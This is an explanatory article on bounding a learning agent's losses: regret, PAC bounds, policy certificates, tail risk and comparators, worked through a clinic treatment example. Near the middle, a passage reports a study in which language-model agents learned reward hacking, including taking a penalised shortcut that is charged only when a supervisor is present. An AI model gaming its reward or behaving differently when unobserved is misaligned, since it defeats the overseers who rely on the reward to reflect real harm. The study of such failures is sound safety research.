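# Bounding how much an agent can lose while it learns

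## How a learning agent falls short of the best it could do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its later choices to earn more. Engineers use the method for games, robots, power systems and the fine-tuning of language models, and researchers have proposed it for medical treatment. An agent that is still learning will sometimes do much worse than it could, and usually nobody can observe how much worse. Since the 1980s, theorists have looked for ways to bound this loss. Some of their guarantees limit the total loss over a long run, called total regret, while others consist of a figure that the agent announces before it acts, called a policy certificate. These guarantees share a few definitions.

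### States, actions and rewards

At each step the agent observes a state, which is a description of its present situation, and picks an action. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives a patient's vital signs as an example of a state and the choice of a treatment as an example of an action. The agent then receives a reward, which is a single number, and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as the treatment of one patient. The return of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards in an episode, so it is an average over chance outcomes and not the total from any single run.

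The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. The finite version, which is the main subject of *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), has S states, A actions and H steps in each episode. Taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. These probabilities may differ between steps of the episode, but they do not depend on how the agent reached its current state. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so an episode's return lies between 0 and H.

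An agent that knew all these probabilities could work out the best policy without learning. It would start at the last step and find the best action in each state, then move back one step and choose the actions with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected later reward, and so on to the first step. With 10 states, 3 actions and 5 steps, this means calculating 150 numbers. An agent that does not know the probabilities has to learn. Trying every policy would be impractical, because even this small problem has 3 to the power of 50 policies, about 7 followed by 23 zeros, not counting those that choose actions at random.

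The shortfall of an agent in a given episode now has an exact definition. If πₖ is the policy that the agent uses in episode k, its optimality gap is

Δₖ = (best achievable return) − (return of πₖ).

The gap is always between 0 and H. It is 0 when the agent follows an optimal policy, even if it happens to collect little reward in that episode.

### A clinic with three treatments

Suppose a clinic lets a learning agent choose each patient's treatment. Each patient is one episode with one decision, and the reward is 1 for a cure and 0 for a failure. Doctors know from long experience that the standard treatment cures 60% of patients. There are also two new treatments, A and B. A cures 75% of patients and B cures 30%, but neither the agent nor anyone at the clinic knows this.

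| Treatment | True cure rate (the return) | Optimality gap | What the agent knows at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.60 | 0.15 | The rate is 0.60 |
| New treatment A | 0.75 | 0 | Nothing |
| New treatment B | 0.30 | 0.45 | Nothing |

In the notation of the previous pages, this is a Markov decision process with S = 1, A = 3 and H = 1. Theorists call the one-state case a multi-armed bandit, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with different payout rates. According to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), the original application was the design of "ethical" medical trials, which aimed to yield useful data while harming patients as little as possible.

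The clinic example serves only to put numbers on the definitions, and it is idealised. It assumes that patients arrive independently from one unchanging population and that the result of each treatment is known before the next patient arrives. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2013), in *Revisiting the multi-armed bandit model for the optimal design of clinical trials*, report that trial designers have rarely used bandit schemes in practice, chiefly because shifting patients towards the treatment that seems to be doing better can make a trial much less able to detect a real difference. *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, a personal account of the field, defends the bandit as an ideal model for trials and records that clinical researchers strongly disagreed.

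A single reward doesn't show the agent how large the gap was. If the agent gives B to a patient who recovers, the reward is 1, the highest possible, even though the gap in that episode is 0.45. If it gives A to the next patient and the treatment fails, the reward is 0, even though the gap is zero. Neither event is unusual, since B cures three patients in ten and A fails one in four. Dann, Li and colleagues (2019) note in *Policy Certificates* that, in general, the gaps stay hidden and the agent observes only a sum of rewards, which is one random draw around the return of its policy.

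Averaging over many patients lets the agent estimate the return of the policy it follows, but not the best return. If it gave B to a thousand people, about 300 would recover, and it would know B's return fairly well. To calculate the gap, it would also need the best return, 0.75, which it can learn only by giving A. At the outset, the agent knows only that the best return is at least 0.60, because the standard treatment achieves that, and at most 1. The gap of the standard treatment is therefore between 0 and 0.40.

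### Why the agent must explore

An agent that never gives A will never find out that A is better. It therefore has to explore, which means choosing some actions to learn what they do, even though this may reduce its reward. The opposite of exploration is exploitation, which means choosing whatever looks best on present evidence.

An agent that tries each option only briefly can settle on a worse one for good. Take a "greedy" agent, which tries each new treatment on one patient and from then on always gives the treatment with the highest average so far. With probability 0.25, A fails on its first patient. Its average is then 0, against 0.60 for the standard treatment, so the agent never gives A again and the average stays at 0. The agent settles on the standard treatment, perhaps after a lucky spell with B, and has a gap of 0.15 on every patient after that. At least one clinic in four would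 end up like this. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) cites this kind of lock-in as the well-known failure of greedy choice. It also proves that greedy choice succeeds in some problems where the known structure of the rewards lets an agent recognise a bad action from that action's own average. The clinic has no such structure, since a cure rate of 0.60 under one treatment is no evidence about another.

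A greedy rule gives each patient the treatment with the best record so far. *Adaptive treatment allocation and selection in multi-arm clinical trials* cites earlier results by Villar and others in which a trial that follows this rule has a very low probability of ever identifying the best treatment. Later patients then miss out on better treatments that were not tried on earlier ones. The difficulty is partly that, as the paper acknowledges, a patient who wants to be cured should prefer the treatment the greedy rule picks.

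Exploration also keeps performance from improving steadily with experience. Suppose the agent has given A to fifty patients and then, to learn more about B, gives B to the fifty-first. The chance of a cure falls from 0.75 to 0.30, and the agent could not have predicted this from the fifty earlier results. In tasks with many states the fall can be larger, because a single change of policy may take the agent into a region where it has no experience and must guess at every later choice in the episode. Dann and colleagues observe that such sharp drops are common during learning, particularly when the agent starts exploring a new part of the state space. They contrast this with supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples and more data usually improves performance.

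Besides deliberate exploration, a change in the cases an agent meets can also widen the gap. In one simulation, Dann and colleagues let an agent learn for two million episodes and then changed the mix of cases. The gap rose sharply, even though it had long been small. Something similar would happen at a clinic if a new group of patients began to arrive who respond differently to the treatments.

The crudest way to explore is to choose at random some of the time. An agent might give the apparently best treatment to 90% of patients and pick one of the three at random for the rest. Once it has found that A is best, its return is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.73, where 0.55 is the average of the three cure rates. That is only 0.02 below the best possible return, but the gap never shrinks, and one patient in thirty still receives B long after the evidence against B is overwhelming. A better method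 would explore only where the agent is still uncertain, which requires a measure of its uncertainty.

### Confidence intervals and optimism

A confidence interval is a range, computed from data, that contains the true value except with a small probability δ, called the failure probability. With δ = 0.05, if many clinics each collected data and computed an interval in the same way, at most 5% of them would get an interval that misses the true value, and no clinic could tell whether it was one of them.

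For rewards between 0 and 1 a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the interval directly. After n patients on one treatment, the true cure rate lies within

r = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the observed average, with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05 this comes to 0.43 after 10 patients and 0.14 after 100. To halve the width of the interval, the clinic needs four times as many patients.

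The formula also shows how many patients are needed to detect a gap of a given size. If A has cured 75% of its patients so far, its interval lies entirely above the standard treatment's 60% only when r drops below 0.15, which takes 82 patients. B's average of 30% is twice as far from 60%, so 21 patients are enough. In general, the number needed grows with one over the square of the difference, so an agent quickly recognizes a terrible action but takes a long time to rule out one that is only slightly worse than the best.

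The formula holds for a number of patients fixed in advance, but a learning agent looks at its results after every patient and uses them to decide whether to continue. Slivkins gives the example of an algorithm that tries an action twice and tries it a third time only if the first two trials brought no reward; the rewards it has collected are then no longer independent draws. He therefore uses a wider interval, with r = √(2 ln T / n) for a run of T episodes. It holds for all actions at all times together except with probability at most 2/T², or two in a million for a thousand patients. With this interval, the clinic would need more than 600 patients to separate A from the standard treatment, instead of the 82 required by the simple formula. The clinic example keeps to the simple formula for readability.

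Once the agent has these intervals, it can follow the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty, which Chen and colleagues trace to Lai and Robbins in 1985. The upper end of each action's interval is the highest value that the data still allow, and the agent chooses the action whose upper end is highest. An action's upper end can be high because its average is high or because the agent has hardly tried it, and either is a reason to choose it.

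Suppose the agent has given each new treatment to ten patients, with seven cures under A and three under B. The interval for A runs from 0.27 to 1 and the one for B from 0 to 0.73. The standard treatment needs no interval because its rate is known to be 0.60. The optimistic agent gives A next. It would also have recovered from the accident that trapped the greedy agent, because after one failure the interval for A still reaches 1. The agent can abandon A for the standard treatment only if the upper end of A's interval falls below 0.60. Since A's true rate is 0.75, that can happen only if the interval doesn't contain the true rate.

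Optimism has a useful consequence for the size of the gap. As long as all the intervals hold, the upper end for the best action is at least the best return. The action that the agent picks has an upper end at least as high, and its true return lies below that upper end by no more than the width of its interval. Hence

gap of the chosen action ≤ width of its interval.

The agent cannot observe the left-hand side, but it can compute the right-hand side from its own data. After ten patients the bound is still too loose to be of much use. For treatment A it is 0.73, although the true gap is zero. The bound tightens with each additional patient who receives that treatment.

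The principle is incautious because the agent gives untried actions the benefit of the doubt, whatever harm they may do. Without A, the agent in the example would have preferred B, with its upper end of 0.73, to a standard treatment with twice B's observed success, and would have kept giving B until about the twenty-first patient.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) included this problem, under the name "safe exploration", in a list of five AI safety problems. Their example was a cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. They noted that common exploration methods, whether random or optimistic, make no attempt to avoid such dangers, and that the problem already had a sizable literature, arguably the largest of the five. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defined safe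 exploration as minimizing the undesirable behaviour or harm that arises from an algorithm's learning process, and its main example was self-driving cars on public roads.

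## Why the size of the gap matters for safety, and when it misleads

An agent with a large optimality gap earns much less reward than it could, which is not in itself dangerous. The gap matters for safety only if four things are true: losses during learning fall on real people or systems, nobody can observe the gap, people who could step in can act only on what they know beforehand, and the reward measures what matters. In that case, having a bound on the gap before the agent acts improves safety because it gives someone the chance to prevent a loss.

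Whether an agent's losses harm anyone depends on where it learns. A bad episode in a clinic may leave a patient uncured, whereas one in a simulator only wastes some computing time. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the field as covering problems where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints matters during learning, deployment or both. Training an agent in a simulator and then freezing its policy may not be enough to prevent losses in deployment. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, argue that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet new situations once it is in use, and that machine-learning models often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings.

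As the clinic example showed, the gap is hidden. Timing also matters, because a doctor can replace treatment B before the patient takes it but not afterwards. Suppose the agent is guaranteed to lose at most 45 cures to exploration over 1,000 patients. That figure helps the clinic decide whether to use the agent. But 100 patients could receive B within that limit, and the doctor can't tell from it whether the next patient will be one of them. More generally, Dann and colleagues say that a bound on the total gives no useful guarantee for any single gap, because it doesn't identify which gaps are small. Steier adds that a trial cannot keep assigning a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while the algorithm converges.

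Making the gap small and knowing how large it is are separate aims. An agent that gives A already has a gap of zero, but ten patients are far too few to establish this. Now suppose the clinic has tried each new treatment on 1,000 patients and the averages came out close to the true rates. If it kept giving B, it would know that the gap was about 0.45, give or take 0.09, but each patient would still lose that much. Dann and colleagues pursue the second aim. They contrast their method with safe-exploration methods that guarantee steadily increasing performance. Theirs does not restrict exploration, but shows users its effect and lets them choose whether to intervene. A certificate therefore protects a patient only if someone reads it and has a better treatment to offer.

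### Poor outcomes with a small gap, and good ones with a large gap

The best achievable return depends on which actions are available to the agent, and it may be poor. Suppose the clinic also treats a second disease, for which the best of three treatments cures 20% of patients and the others cure 15% and 10%. An agent that always gives the best treatment has a gap of zero, yet four in five patients remain ill. An agent that always gives the worst one has a gap of only 0.10. The standard treatment for the first disease has a larger gap, even though it cures 60% of patients.

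The clinic needs a bound on the return itself. Dann and colleagues propose certificates for both the return and the gap. In their medical example, somebody would have to intervene unless the policy reached a minimum outcome, which is a condition on the return. In finance, a bound on the gap helps to assess how much an agent could lose while it learns a trading strategy. Knowing both quantities also helps the doctor choose a remedy. If the gap is 0.10, switching to another treatment on the list would help. When the gap is zero and the return is 0.20, no treatment on the list would be better, so the doctor should look beyond it, perhaps to a specialist hospital.

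A bound on the gap guarantees a minimum return when the best return has a known minimum. For the first disease, the best treatment cures at least 60% of patients, so a gap of at most 0.10 guarantees a cure rate of at least 50%. If no treatment for a disease has a known effect, the same bound doesn't guarantee any minimum cure rate.

A large gap can also be harmless. Suppose every patient with a mild infection recovers under any treatment, and the reward is 1 for recovery within a day and 0.4 for recovery within three days. An agent that always gives the slower treatment has a gap of 0.6, which is larger than B's gap in the original example. If staff were told to step in whenever the gap might exceed 0.4, they would spend their time on patients who were going to recover anyway. A threshold on the return avoids this, provided that whoever sets it understands the reward scale, because a return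 of 0.4 is acceptable for the mild infection but would be bad for the first disease.

### Averages and rare disasters

Both the gap and the return are averages over chance outcomes. Suppose one policy for running a machine never loses anything, and a second does equally well except that it loses 1,000 points in one episode out of 100,000. The second policy's gap is 1,000/100,000, or 0.01 points, the same as that of a policy that makes a one-point mistake in every hundredth episode. An agent would be slow to learn from experience that the second policy is worse than the first, because it needs about 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing the large loss even once.

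The usual remedy is to examine the tail of the distribution, meaning the worst outcomes and how likely they are. *Return Capping* (2025) gives the standard definitions. Let Z be the total reward that the agent actually collects in one episode, which varies by chance. The value at risk at level x, written VaRₓ(Z), is the smallest number z for which Z is at most z with probability at least x. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages these values over the worst share α of outcomes:

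CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaRₓ(Z) dx.

With α = 0.05 this is the average result of the worst 5% of episodes. For the policy with the rare disaster, VaRₓ is −1,000 for x up to 0.00001 and 0 beyond that, so its CVaR is −0.01/α for any α of at least 0.00001. At α = 1 this is simply the mean, −0.01. It is −0.2 at 5% and −1 at 1%, and it reaches −1,000 only at 0.001%. An operator who checked the worst 5% of episodes would still see a loss of only a fifth of a point. The measure works if α matches the rarity of the disaster, and the operator may not know how rare the disaster is. (A shorter formula, the expected value of Z given that Z is at most VaR_α, is valid only for continuous outcomes. Here it would give −0.01 at 5% and at 1% alike.)

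CVaR is also harder to optimize than the mean, because it cannot be optimized directly by working backwards from the last step. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* that the CVaR of an episode depends on its entire course and does not break down into such steps. The classical solution adds a continuous variable to the state that in effect tracks the reward so far. Dann and colleagues restricted their certificates to the expected return and left those for CVaR to future work.

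If many clinics run the same algorithm on the same treatments, their regret, the sum of the gaps over all patients so far, will differ because some clinics have bad luck with their early results. Theorists have mostly tried to minimize the average regret across clinics. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, proved that when an algorithm is tuned to the lowest possible average, its regret has a very heavy tail for certain families of reward distributions. The probability of a regret above x then falls only about as fast as 1/x over a wide range, so a regret above 10x is still about a tenth as likely as one above x.

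In the clinic, such losses arise because optimized algorithms keep the upper end of each interval just high enough for good average performance. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) uses a rule that, without its smaller terms, gives a treatment that has failed on all of its first n patients an upper end of 1 − t^(−1/n) when patient t arrives. The agent tries the treatment again once this figure exceeds the standard treatment's 0.60, which happens when t passes 2.5ⁿ. If A fails on its first five patients, the agent does not try it again until about patient 98. If A fails on its first eight, the agent waits until about patient 1,526. A bad start with one more failure is a quarter as likely, but it makes the wait 2.5 times as long.

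In the clinic, then, the tail is lighter than 1/x. This fits Panda and Agrawal's finding that the class of bounded rewards lacks the property that implies the 1/x law. They still warn that optimal algorithms can have large regret with non-negligible probability, which in a trial could mean many patients on worse treatments. Fan and Glynn show that extra exploration makes the tail lighter, so an agent that explores more is more cautious here. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (2023) develops policies that keep expected regret low while making very large regret much less likely.

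Averaging over time can also mislead. Under many guarantees, the average regret per episode shrinks to zero. Plaut and colleagues object that this goal implicitly assumes catastrophe is impossible, since it permits any number of mistakes, however serious, as long as the average shrinks. Suppose the chance of an irreparable accident is 1/2 in the first episode, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and so on. Over 1,000 episodes the average chance is about 0.65% and still falling, but the chance of getting through all of them without an accident is 1 in 1,001.

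### When the reward leaves out the harm

The cases so far concern how to summarize the reward, but a more serious objection is that the reward itself may be wrong. Suppose treatment A cures 75% of patients but permanently damages the kidneys of one in ten, while the other two treatments cause no kidney damage. The reward counts only cures. An agent that picks treatments at random injures about 33 patients in 1,000. An agent that has learned perfectly gives A to everyone, which reduces the gap to zero but injures 100. The harm grows as the gap shrinks, so a clinic that tracked only the gap would think its results were improving.

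One remedy is to penalize injuries in the reward. If the clinic subtracts c points for each injury, A's return becomes 0.75 − 0.1c, and the standard treatment becomes the best choice once c exceeds 1.5. Somebody then has to decide how many cures an injury is worth. Alternatively, the clinic can count injuries separately and set a limit on them. Both remedies require somebody to have anticipated kidney damage.

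The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for behaviour that maximizes a proxy reward while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, measured the effect in text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017. The agent sees one reward, while the experimenters keep a second, hidden score for safety. In one puzzle, the short route to the goal crosses a tile that deducts points from the agent's reward only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always counts the violation. After training, a model with 14 billion parameters reached an observed reward of about 40, roughly the maximum, and a hidden score of about 25, where about 40 was possible. Its gap was therefore close to zero by the reward it saw and about 15 by the hidden score. Çağatan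 and Zhao ran out of budget before this run had fully converged, but the same models showed no such divergence between the two scores before training.

In a second puzzle, a boat should complete laps of a track. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to move back and forth over a single arrow tile instead, which earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. A much larger model without this training completed laps and earned 24 in observed reward and 48 in the hidden score, so the observed reward barely distinguished the two behaviours. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to a lack of exploration, because the models found a rewarding habit at once and never tried the laps. These are toy environments, and Çağatan and Zhao name a demonstration in tool-using or coding agents as the next step.

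### The choice of comparator

A gap is the difference between the agent's return and that of a comparator, the policy it is measured against, so every bound on the gap needs a comparator. So far the comparator has been the best policy. The table shows how the shortfall changes with other comparators in a clinic where A injures one patient in ten and the reward counts only cures. A negative shortfall means the agent earns a higher return than the comparator.

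| Comparator | Its cure rate | Shortfall of an agent that always gives the standard treatment | Shortfall of an agent that always gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy of all: always A | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Best policy that injures at most 5% of patients: A for half, standard for half | 0.675 | 0.075 | −0.075 |
| Baseline policy: always standard | 0.60 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Mentor: a doctor who gives B to one patient in five and the standard treatment to the rest | 0.54 | −0.06 | −0.21 |

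The best policy overall is the most demanding comparator, but it is the wrong target when the reward is faulty. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) instead measures regret against the best policy that keeps a separately measured cost below a limit. An agent can earn more reward than this comparator by breaking the limit, as the agent that always gives A does in the table, so the shortfall means little without a separate check on injuries.

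A baseline policy is a practical comparison because people already use it and can measure its return. If the baseline is a hospital's current treatment policy, a shortfall of zero means that patients do as well on average as they did before the agent arrived. The hospital may value this more than an uncertain distance from an unknown optimum, but a shortfall of zero does not show how much better patients could do.

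When an agent learns from a mentor, the guarantee is limited by how safe the mentor is. Plaut and colleagues allow the mentor to be suboptimal but require the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe to be close to the mentor's. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) sets the same goal. If the mentor has only a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, an agent that meets this goal perfectly may still have a 10% chance of causing one.

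A weak comparator can also let an agent do badly where it matters most. In the essay *online guarantees and ai control*, a predictor counts as good if it does as well as the best member of a chosen class, such as all strategies that a living human could carry out. A predictor that far surpasses humans on some trivial detail could build up a surplus there, make completely wrong predictions in the few cases that matter, and still match the best human overall. Similarly, in the clinic, an agent that gives A to 100 patients gains 15 expected cures over the baseline, and if it then gives B to 50 patients, it loses 15. Its total shortfall is zero, although 50 people received the worst treatment available.

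The essay proposes also comparing the system with simple modifications of itself, such as a human who can consult the predictor and overrule it. The agent in the clinic fails that test, because a doctor who accepted its choice of A and replaced B with the standard treatment would cure 15 more patients on average. The essay calls this approach unsatisfying but offers no better one.

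## Guarantees on total loss and on the number of bad episodes

Most research on reinforcement learning, according to Steier, measures performance by regret, the sum of the optimality gaps so far. After K episodes the regret is

R(K) = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K.

A regret bound is a limit, proved before the agent starts, on its total loss over K episodes. A bound on expected regret limits the average over all possible runs, while a high-probability bound limits the regret of a single run with probability at least 1 − δ. Either kind is useful if it grows more slowly than K, because the average loss per episode then shrinks towards zero. In finite Markov decision processes, the best worst-case bounds grow like √K, so running four times as many episodes doubles the limit on total loss and halves the limit on average loss.

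Very different runs can have the same regret. The table shows three possible histories of the clinic's first 1,000 patients. The gap is 0.45 for each patient on B, 0.15 for each on the standard treatment and 0 for each on A.

| History | Patients on B | Patients on standard | Patients on A | Regret | Patients with a gap above 0.2 | Patients with a gap above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 60 | 900 | 27 | 40 | 100 |
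| Second | 60 | 0 | 940 | 27 | 60 | 60 |
| Third | 0 | 180 | 820 | 27 | 0 | 180 |

In each history the clinic can expect 723 cures, 27 fewer than if it had given A to everyone. In the third, nobody received a worse treatment than the clinic offered before the agent arrived, but in the second, 60 people received one that works half as often. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) criticize regret for this reason in *Unifying PAC and Regret*. They argue that in drug treatment one would like to distinguish a few severe complications from many minor side effects, which a sum of gaps cannot do.

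### Counting the bad episodes

The main alternative is to count episodes instead of adding up losses. Choose a tolerance ε, and let N_ε be the number of episodes, over the agent's whole life, in which the gap exceeds ε. An algorithm has a PAC bound F if

P( N_ε > F(ε, δ) ) ≤ δ.

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", because the guarantee tolerates a gap of up to ε and can fail with probability up to δ. Steier uses the term for a closely related guarantee, that the agent will output a policy with a gap of at most ε after a given number of episodes. The smallest number of episodes that works for every finite problem is of order SAH³/ε². For the small problem with 10 states, 3 actions and 5 steps, this comes to 15,000 episodes when ε = 0.5, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

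In the clinic, a PAC bound of 50 patients at a tolerance of 0.2 rules out the second history and permits the other two. But it does not limit smaller gaps. An agent that gives everyone the standard treatment always has a gap of 0.15, so N₀.₂ is zero, although the clinic loses 150 cures in every 1,000 patients. Dann and colleagues point out that many algorithms with PAC guarantees behave like this by design, because they stop learning once they have found a policy within the tolerance.

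A tolerance of 0.1 would reveal that agent's losses, but it would also count gaps of 0.15 and 0.45 equally. At that tolerance, the third history is the worst of the three and the second is the best. At a tolerance of 0.2, the order is reversed.

A uniform-PAC bound, which Dann and colleagues introduced, removes the need to choose:

P( N_ε > F(ε, δ) for some ε > 0 ) ≤ δ.

A uniform-PAC guarantee requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes with a gap above the tolerance stays within the limit for every tolerance in the same run. The agent's gap therefore converges to zero with at least that probability. An agent that settles on the standard treatment fails this requirement, because the number of patients with a gap above 0.1 grows without end.

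The optimistic agent from the clinic example shows how to derive such a count. While its intervals hold, its gap is at most 2r, the width of the chosen treatment's interval. It can therefore pick a treatment with a gap above ε only while 2r is larger than ε, which limits such picks to at most 2 ln(2/δ)/ε² patients for each new treatment. With δ = 0.05 for each interval, the limit is 7.4/ε² for one new treatment and about 15/ε² for two. All three histories in the table satisfy this bound, which allows up to 74 patients with a gap of 0.45.

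A real guarantee needs a wider interval than this simple one. Earlier algorithms used intervals proportional to √(log K / n), where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action. Such an interval slowly widens while the agent isn't trying the action, so the agent eventually tries it again. With Slivkins's interval, recomputed as patients arrive, the agent would have given B to about 130 people after a million patients and about 205 after a billion, and the number would never stop growing. Dann and colleagues' algorithm, UBEV, instead uses intervals that depend only on the action's own record and are proportional to √(ln ln n / n) for large n. The ln ln n term grows very slowly, from 1.5 at n = 100 to 2.6 at n = 1,000,000.

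### From counts to totals

A count at every tolerance contains enough information to recover the total. In the first history, 100 patients have a gap of at least 0.15, and 40 of them have a further 0.30 on top of that, so the regret is 100 × 0.15 + 40 × 0.30 = 27. In general, the regret is the number of episodes with a gap above ε, integrated over all ε from 0 to H. That number can exceed neither K nor the uniform-PAC limit, which gives the bound in the form that Steier states:

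R(K) ≤ ∫₀^H min{ K, F(ε, δ) } dε, up to a constant factor.

Take F = C₂/ε². For tolerances below √(C₂/K), the smaller of the two quantities is K, and this part of the integral equals √(C₂K). The remaining part is at most √(C₂K) as well. A term C₁/ε in the count adds C₁ times a logarithm. Dann and colleagues prove a version that also allows for logarithmic factors in F. If the count is of order C₁/ε + C₂/ε², then with probability at least 1 − δ, and for all K at once, the regret is at most of order

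√(C₂K) + C₁ + C₂,

again up to logarithms.

For the clinic's count of 15/ε², the integral gives a regret of at most 230 after 1,000 patients and about 2,430 after 100,000, so the bound on the average loss per patient falls from 0.23 to 0.024. The bound of 230 is far above the actual regret of 27, and even above the 150 cures the clinic would lose if it never tried anything new. Over 1,000 patients, the guarantee therefore gives the clinic no reason to use the agent.

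A PAC bound for a single tolerance cannot produce this result. At a tolerance of 0.1, under the same count, up to 1,500 patients may have any gap up to 1, and every other patient may lose up to 0.1. After 100,000 patients the limit is 1,500 + 9,850 = 11,350, and it rises by 0.1 with each further patient. A designer who knows K in advance can choose the tolerance to suit it. If gaps are at most 1 and the count is 1/ε², setting ε = K^(-1/3) makes the large and small gaps each contribute about K^(2/3) to the bound. For a million episodes that is 10,000 each, while the uniform bound is of order 1,000. Dann and colleagues show that the K^(2/3) bound cannot be improved in general, because for some problems and algorithms with such a PAC bound the regret is this large.

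The conversion doesn't work in the other direction. An agent that gives B to patients 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and A to everyone else, loses only 2.7 cures over the first million patients, but it never stops making the worst choice. Any regret bound that grows without limit, however slowly, allows infinitely many bad episodes if they are far enough apart.

Dann and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can have both a finite PAC bound for small tolerances and an expected regret that grows more slowly than K on every problem. An agent with a finite number of bad episodes must eventually abandon B for good. If B were the best treatment, an unlucky series of failures could still lead the agent to abandon it. The agent would then keep losing at a constant rate, and however improbable such runs are, they eventually make the average regret grow in proportion to K. An agent can avoid this only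 by returning to every treatment forever. A clinic that wants a finite number of bad episodes must therefore accept a small chance of a permanent mistake.

### The next patient

The 60 people who received B in the second history could have been the first 60 patients, the last 60, or about one in every 17. PAC and uniform-PAC bounds don't depend on the order, so they help a doctor facing the next patient no more than a regret bound does. They also don't limit how bad the next episode may be. The count of 15/ε² still allows up to 15 patients to have a gap close to 1, and because the gaps are hidden, nobody can check how many such patients have already been treated.

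A policy certificate, announced before each episode, addresses this directly. Another approach is to require that large gaps stop occurring after a while. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, define a guarantee of the form

P( Δₖ ≤ F(δ, k) for every episode k ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where F eventually falls as k grows, for example like 1/√k. Their concern is that a uniform-PAC algorithm may still play a very bad policy at some late but finite time, and clinical trials are one of their examples.

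This guarantee implies the earlier ones. If the gap in episode k is at most c/√k for every k, a gap above ε can occur only in the first c²/ε² episodes, and the regret after K episodes is at most 2c√K. Liu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a bound on the gap that shrinks faster than 1/√k on every bandit problem.

Algorithms that eliminate actions achieve this rate up to logarithms. In the clinic, such an agent would rotate through the three treatments and permanently drop one once its interval lay entirely below another's. With the simple intervals, and if the observed averages stayed near the true rates, it would drop B after 21 patients on each treatment, or 63 in all. It would then alternate between A and the standard treatment until each had been given to 82 patients. From about patient 186 onwards, everyone would receive A, so the regret would stop growing at about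 22.

Optimistic algorithms do worse by this measure. Those whose intervals widen with the logarithm of time keep returning to bad actions forever, so they have no such guarantee. Liu and colleagues also examine lil'UCB, an optimistic algorithm that avoids this logarithm and has a nearly optimal uniform-PAC bound. They construct two-action problems in which lil'UCB's gap is at least of order k^(−1/4) at some late episode k. For k = 10,000 this is 0.1, compared with 0.01 for the best possible rate, ignoring constants and logarithms.

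Elimination also has drawbacks. Liu and colleagues note that optimistic algorithms typically have lower regret at first and higher regret only later, so a clinic with few patients might prefer them. An agent that uses elimination also has a probability of up to δ of eliminating A by mistake, after which it never gives A again.

The guarantee is still far from practical for problems with many states. Liu and colleagues' algorithm goes through every deterministic policy, and even the small problem with 10 states has far too many of them. The bound on its gap is of order √(S³AH⁵/k). If we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound in that problem falls below 5, the largest possible loss, only after about 375,000 episodes, and reaches 0.5 after 37.5 million.

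### Runs that go badly wrong

Fan and Glynn's proof of the heavy tail described earlier also shows how very large losses arise. It covers algorithms whose expected regret grows in proportion to log K, the slowest rate theory allows. Such an agent can suffer a very large loss only by underrating A, and it then gives A to only about log K of K patients. A streak of unlucky results whose length is proportional to log K is therefore enough to sustain the mistake. The probability of such a streak falls exponentially with its length, so it falls only as a power of K. Overrating B for equally long would take good luck on a number of patients proportional to K, which is far less likely.

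The clinic's lighter tail still follows a power law. Each further failure at the start makes a bad run a quarter as likely and about 2.5 times as long, so the probability of a regret above x falls roughly as x^(−1.5), where 1.5 is about ln 4 / ln 2.5. A regret ten times as large is about one thirty-third as likely. Fan and Glynn derive the same exponent for KL-UCB, an algorithm of this class. If A cured only 62% of patients, the exponent would be 1.06, and a regret ten times as large would be about one eleventh as likely. The tail is therefore heaviest when the best treatment is only slightly better than the next, although the loss per patient is then small.

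Where the 1/x law holds, the average regret grows like log K, but the average of its square grows at least roughly in proportion to K. Fan and Glynn show that if the designer underestimates how much the rewards of the best action vary, even the average regret can grow almost in proportion to K. Correlated rewards have a similar effect, which could matter to a clinic if patients with the same form of a disease arrive in clusters. Exploring more makes large regrets less likely and gives some protection against wrong assumptions about the rewards. An agent that explores 1 + b times as much has a tail exponent of at least 1 + b, so with twice the exploration, a regret ten times as large is about a hundredth as likely, instead of a tenth.

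### A small total with an unlimited peak

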